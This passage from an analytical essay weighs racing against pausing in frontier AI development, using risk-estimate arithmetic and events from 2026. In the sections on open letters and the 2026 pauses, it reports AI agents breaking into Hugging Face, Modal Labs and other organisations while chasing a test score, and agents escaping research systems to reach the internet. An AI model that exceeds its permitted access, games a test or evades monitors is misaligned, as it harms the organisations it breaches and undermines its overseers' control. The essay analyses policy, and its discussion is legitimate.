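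But every company can reason this way. Suppose two equally careful companies each put their own risk at 10% and the other's at 15%. Both will race. If the true risk from either is 12.5%, and each had a 90% chance of going ahead after the other stopped, then either could have reduced the risk to 11.25% by stopping. A company should therefore be suspicious of any estimate that makes it safer than its rivals, particularly when that estimate is also good for business.

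Amodei has another reason for staying at the frontier, which he calls a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often become much more interested in the practice. This would lower *b*, the risk from rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could set the same example from second place, and that Anthropic's racing pushes the others to race too.

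#### Authoritarian control

So far the comparison has counted only catastrophe. Someone who fears that an authoritarian government would use superintelligence to rule the world permanently may think a rival's success would be terrible even if its system worked perfectly. Suppose this outcome is certain if the rival succeeds, and half as bad as extinction. With the original numbers, a unilateral pause then has an expected loss of

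0.90 × (15% + 85% × 0.5) ≈ 52%

of the loss from extinction, compared with 10% for racing, plus haste. Even if it is only a tenth as bad, the figure for pausing is 21%. A judgement about dictatorship can therefore outweigh a five-point difference in p(doom).

This is probably the best argument for racing against China, though it is much weaker as an argument for racing against another American company. But anyone whose p(doom) already includes permanent dictatorship would count it twice if they used this argument, and the winner's own leaders might abuse their power. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this kind of enmity also makes teams abandon their precautions.

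#### Safety research during a pause

*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that a pause would make safety research worse by confining researchers to weak systems. Amodei also thought in 2023 that slowing down made little sense, because models couldn't yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception. By September 2026 he considered the situation "totally different". According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies use the time to improve alignment.

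The economist Robin Hanson still expects little benefit from waiting. In *This Time Is Always Different*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that people learn about AI mostly by using it, and that committees with the power to block a change have typically blocked it indefinitely. He also finds the powers needed to enforce a global pause frightening in themselves.

Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, has the opposite worry about learning from experience. He told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that all the evidence so far comes from models below human level in important respects, and he expects their behaviour to change when they surpass the people supervising them. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that was fairly good at avoiding racist answers to factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry,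 it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Irving wants more mathematical theory and scaled-down experiments, which researchers could continue during a pause.

How long it is worth waiting depends on whether Hanson or Irving is right. If Hanson is right, a pause mostly delays the benefits of AI, and people die waiting for them. If Irving is right, building a stronger model may add more danger than knowledge.

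#### Whether anyone could check

A coordinated slowdown needs a way to check that nobody is cheating. The New Indian Express cites the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect from a distance. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

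Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, says in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm that China had halted development doesn't exist yet. He also thinks a treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and he expects Trump and Xi to strike a deal only after an AI disaster that kills many people. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, thinks lasting international rules may come only in response to a crisis.

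Astral Codex Ten's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes opponents who answer every proposal for a mutual pause by attacking a unilateral one. The character who supports a pause suggests that America and China monitor each other's data centres, and thinks this could be less intrusive than nuclear inspections. People could keep using existing models during the pause, but if data centres stay open for this, monitors need access to the machines themselves.

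An agreement doesn't have to be cheat-proof to be worth having. In the original example, it brings the risk down to 3% if the rival complies. Suppose a rival that cheats always wins, and that working secretly and in a hurry raises its risk to 30%. The agreement is still safer than racing at 10% if the chance of cheating is below

(10% − 3%)/(30% − 3%) ≈ 26%.

For someone who thinks rule by that rival would be half as bad as extinction, the limit falls to about 11%. People who fear China most should therefore require the strongest verification before accepting a deal.

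### Could one company stop alone?

Irving thinks companies use the coordination problem as an excuse. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, he told Reuters that they overstate how much stopping depends on coordination and that they could stop unilaterally. In his interview with Reed, he estimated that fewer than ten people, including the heads of AI companies and a few national leaders, could substantially slow development if they agreed to. He said the company heads "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

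Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and puts his own p(doom) at 25%, has argued against a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Mowshowitz's reply, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander wants a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival depends on careful companies still being in the lead if there is no pause. In his view, they give up that chance if they stop alone or their most worried staff resign.

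Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops all its frontier training, and perhaps its small-scale capability research, on terms it defines. It moves staff to alignment and to products based on existing models, and it invites others to join the pause. If they don't, it resumes training.

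Stopping is much easier to justify if the company can restart later. Suppose the risk is 10% if the company keeps racing and 3% if it pauses and others join. If nobody joins and the company never restarts, the risk is 13.5%, so stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of others joining is above one in three. If the company would restart when nobody joins, and the lost time raises the risk only to 11%, the chance has to be above only one in eight, though whether it is even that high is a guess about what a handful of people would do.

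Irving admits that a conditional pause isn't necessarily easier to get than an unconditional one, because the company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about whether its rivals are pausing too. It might restart too early because it has invested heavily in staying ahead, or wait too long while a rival pretends to slow down.

Pausing might also mean giving up less than it seems. Irving thinks people have barely begun to use the models that already exist, so the economy could keep growing for years without new ones. He accepts that stronger models would do more, but says he would still rather have the time.

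Mowshowitz objects to racing partly on moral grounds. He rejects the argument that doing something evil is fine if someone else will do it otherwise. That is a reason not to take part even when the calculation favours racing, much as a doctor might refuse to help with an execution that will go ahead anyway. But he agrees with Alexander that the world should prepare in case a global pause fails, and thinks this is Alexander's strongest point.

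A company can also slow down without stopping. In an essay quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. If he is right, even someone who rejects every kind of pause should want that slowdown, because it reduces *h* and mostly preserves the lead.

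### High, middling and low estimates

The table applies the same comparison to three people with very different views. The rival has a 90% chance of going ahead if the careful developer pauses, and a coordinated slowdown removes 70% of the risk.

| Estimate | Race, before adding haste | Risk if the rival leads | Unilateral pause | Coordinated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 95% | 85.5% | 27% |
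| Middling | 10% | 15% | 13.5% | 3% |
| Low | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.135% | 0.03% |

If the estimated risk is high, racing is a mistake even if haste adds no risk, because a careless rival can't be much more dangerous than a careful developer whose system will probably kill everyone anyway. Stopping alone reduces the risk only a little, so people such as Yudkowsky and Soares put their hopes in an international ban. If a slowdown still left a 27% risk, they would want it to continue until the risk was far lower.

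The choice between racing and pausing is most debatable at middling estimates of risk. Racing is better than a unilateral pause if haste adds little risk, but worse if haste adds a lot or if a pause might persuade others to join. Several leaders of AI companies have given estimates in this range. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, close to Amodei's 25%. By the essay's formula, Musk should prefer a mutual pause to building alone if catastrophe is more than four times as bad as winning is good, and Amodei should if it is more than three times as bad. However, Amodei's 25% includes outcomes less terrible than extinction, so he might reasonably give catastrophe less weight than Musk does.

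For someone with a low estimate, the risk of extinction differs by only about a tenth of a percentage point across the three options, so the choice depends on other considerations. The coordinated slowdown lowers the risk by only 0.07 percentage points, while a year's delay would let 0.75% of people die if advanced AI could have saved them. By that comparison, even a perfectly enforced agreement would justify a delay of only about five weeks, unless future generations are also counted.

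## What companies and governments have done with the estimates

AI companies and governments have rarely cited a probability of catastrophe when they have slowed AI down or refused to. Most of their decisions in 2026 followed security incidents, evidence of what new models could do, or worries about rivals. The estimates may have had more effect by alarming the public.

### Open letters from 2023 to 2026

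In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company paused. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the statement, but it didn't commit them to anything.

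In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence proposed a ban on superintelligence that would end only with strong public support and scientific agreement on safety. The statement had over 50,000 signatures, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. AI companies continued development, but Axios reported that by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence.

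On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed the next letter, "Pacing the Frontier". About a quarter signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026). They wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. These tools would allow a slowdown later, but the signatories didn't call for one immediately, which probably made the letter easier to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

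The letter's stated reason was that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, with unpredictable effects on the speed of progress. The danger had also become more concrete a week earlier, when OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had also got into another company, Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) complained that none of the earlier appeals had "made the slightest difference". That seems right about the speed of development, although the July letter, unlike them, had the support of two of the companies it would affect. The article also quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed because he feared an international race would probably end with every country losing.

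### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic weakened its main safety promise in February 2026 because of what its competitors might do. Since 2023 it had promised not to train or release models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), but it never said what probability would be acceptable.

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It gives the usual argument against a unilateral pause, that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.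 But Anthropic also admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its promise because of rivals it expected to face.

In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons:

- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
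- The American government had moved slowly on AI safety and cared more about competitiveness.
- One company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND describes security that could stop the most capable spy agencies as "currently not possible".

The difficulty of testing models is also a reason to doubt that a company could base its decisions on p(doom). If Anthropic can't tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, it would also struggle to estimate the chance of extinction.

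Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, when cutting corners is most tempting. The July 2026 version of its policy still had an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

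Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that safety promises from any AI company were worthless. Anthropic could fairly reply that openly replacing a promise is better than quietly defining "acceptable" so loosely that it could always comply. But an AI company's promise to pause is mainly useful when competition gives it a strong reason not to, and the new policy removes the promise in many of those cases.

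### The pauses of 2026

Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was also moving resources to safety. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests.

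| Announced or begun | Company | What it held back | Length | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | a late stage of training that prepares models for release | two weeks | its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | several weeks | its models broke into three organisations |
| September | OpenAI | training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | a model got limited internet access |
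| November | Anthropic | the first stage of training for its next model | at least six weeks | no incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier training and had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

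In the three pauses in August and September, the companies stopped because their systems had escaped, and they resumed once they thought they had fixed the weaknesses. They didn't first have to show that superintelligence would be safe. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.1% could support all three pauses just to keep AI agents from breaking into other companies.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days without waiting for its competitors, and later said that this had a "real competitive cost". The pause was much too short to show that a company could stop alone for a year, but it weakens the claim that competition makes every unilateral pause impossible.

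Anthropic's November delay didn't follow this pattern. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident caused it, and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher safety standard. According to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*), the company used the time to fix over 18,000 security issues and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can check whether there was a delay.

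There is some evidence that the delay was real. The same article reports that on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors it had delayed a new model by more than a month to better protect it against theft. False statements to investors can bring legal penalties. But the investor document doesn't show how much the delay cost, and Anthropic released two other models on 9 November.

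### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says two things convinced him. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, a large group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

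In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and in September it asked for a slowdown. Amodei's 25% estimate was a year old by then and came before both decisions, so it can't explain them. Competition explains the February decision much better, and new evidence about AI explains the September one.

Publicity about the estimates may have affected the timing. Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" caused alarm four days before the essay appeared. The blogger Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the alarm made people more receptive to Amodei's proposal. But Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks.

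Amodei didn't want companies to stop training or making technical progress. He proposed three steps:

- Each company lets independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to uncontrolled progress, with governments helping where competition law gets in the way.
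- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Musk also backed the idea, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back what they released (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding back releases would do little about the danger Amodei described, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model.

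Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes harm more likely, but thinks AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader, which is a good reason to want outsiders to set the rules. That benefit doesn't explain why Altman, whose company was behind commercially, also agreed.

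### From a principle to a number of days

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve future models. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Until there is such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days, though its staff may still use the new model for safety and security research during that time.

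The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, was appalled by the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that AI would need six more generations of Anthropic's models to go from the start of full self-improvement to a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Under the legal limit that Amodei proposes, the six waits would total 12 to 18 months.

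Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under Häggström's assumption, the proposed law could add about a year, while Anthropic's own rule adds less than three months. Even these figures are too high if researchers can make good progress with the previous model while they wait.

Anthropic may already be near its own threshold for automated research. Its February policy set that threshold at a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In November METR, which had begun assessing Anthropic from the inside, reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The two figures are close, though METR may not have measured quite the same thing.

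On 30 November, OpenAI also published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would first ask whether people can still monitor the model.

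OpenAI's proposal uses capability thresholds, like most company policies, and doesn't specify how much risk would be acceptable. Companies can measure perplexity, but nobody knows what level would make a loss of control likely. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

### What governments have done

The American government restricted AI in the summer of 2026 because of what particular models could do. In June it issued a directive limiting foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and made the company delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers. Fortune describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. They controlled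 who could use finished models, so they did little to slow the training of stronger ones.

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown. According to Alberto, he said, "Whoever wins AI wins." In China, the state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The criticism had some basis, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Trump and the Global Times both treat AI mainly as a contest between countries, and a p(doom) estimate has little effect on someone who thinks losing that contest would be worse.

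The two governments still agreed on smaller measures. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about advanced AI. The channel was probably easier to accept because it can help contain an accident without requiring either country to slow down.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that has no legal force. Amodei thinks it encourages steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies. In October the administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. But at the end of November Amodei was still outlining what a federal law might contain. He wants the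 law to set a minimum and let states be stricter.

The European Union has the broadest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. As with the American restrictions, officials can act without agreeing on a probability of extinction.

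### Why people who give high estimates keep building

Amodei, who thinks AI has a 25% chance of going terribly wrong, has published one of the fullest explanations of why someone would build it anyway. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risk very small.

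If Anthropic stopped, others, possibly including authoritarian governments, would still build AI, and Amodei thinks his "race to the top" strategy would be much less effective. Someone who thinks the risk is 25% with her company and 30% without it can reasonably see her work as making people safer.

Amodei also has a personal reason to worry about delay. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Altman and Brockman similarly say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They also argue that competition between developers helps prevent any one of them from gaining too much power.

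Critics can accept that the risk depends on people's choices and still find 25% far too high. If 25% is Amodei's overall estimate, it should already account for the choices he expects people to make. The risk may be very small if everyone is careful, but an estimate of 25% suggests considerable doubt that everyone will be.

Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI can be built safely. Amodei also doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong, or why it would then stop. These gaps are serious, particularly because Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and the company has already withdrawn one promise to pause. Mowshowitz adds that the evaluators now working inside AI companies have less access than employees do, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

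He would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would show whether the main obstacle is rivals, which an enforceable treaty could remove, or whether Amodei thinks the benefits justify the risk even when nobody is racing. So far Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the danger from authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. He has not said whether the last two reasons would be enough on their own.

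Häggström compares developing frontier AI to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Amodei proposes to drive more slowly, but a driver who can't see the edge should stop. The analogy leaves out competition from other developers, which is one of Amodei's main reasons for continuing. But it does show that his promise to stop is incomplete, because he hasn't said what evidence or probability of catastrophe would make him do so.
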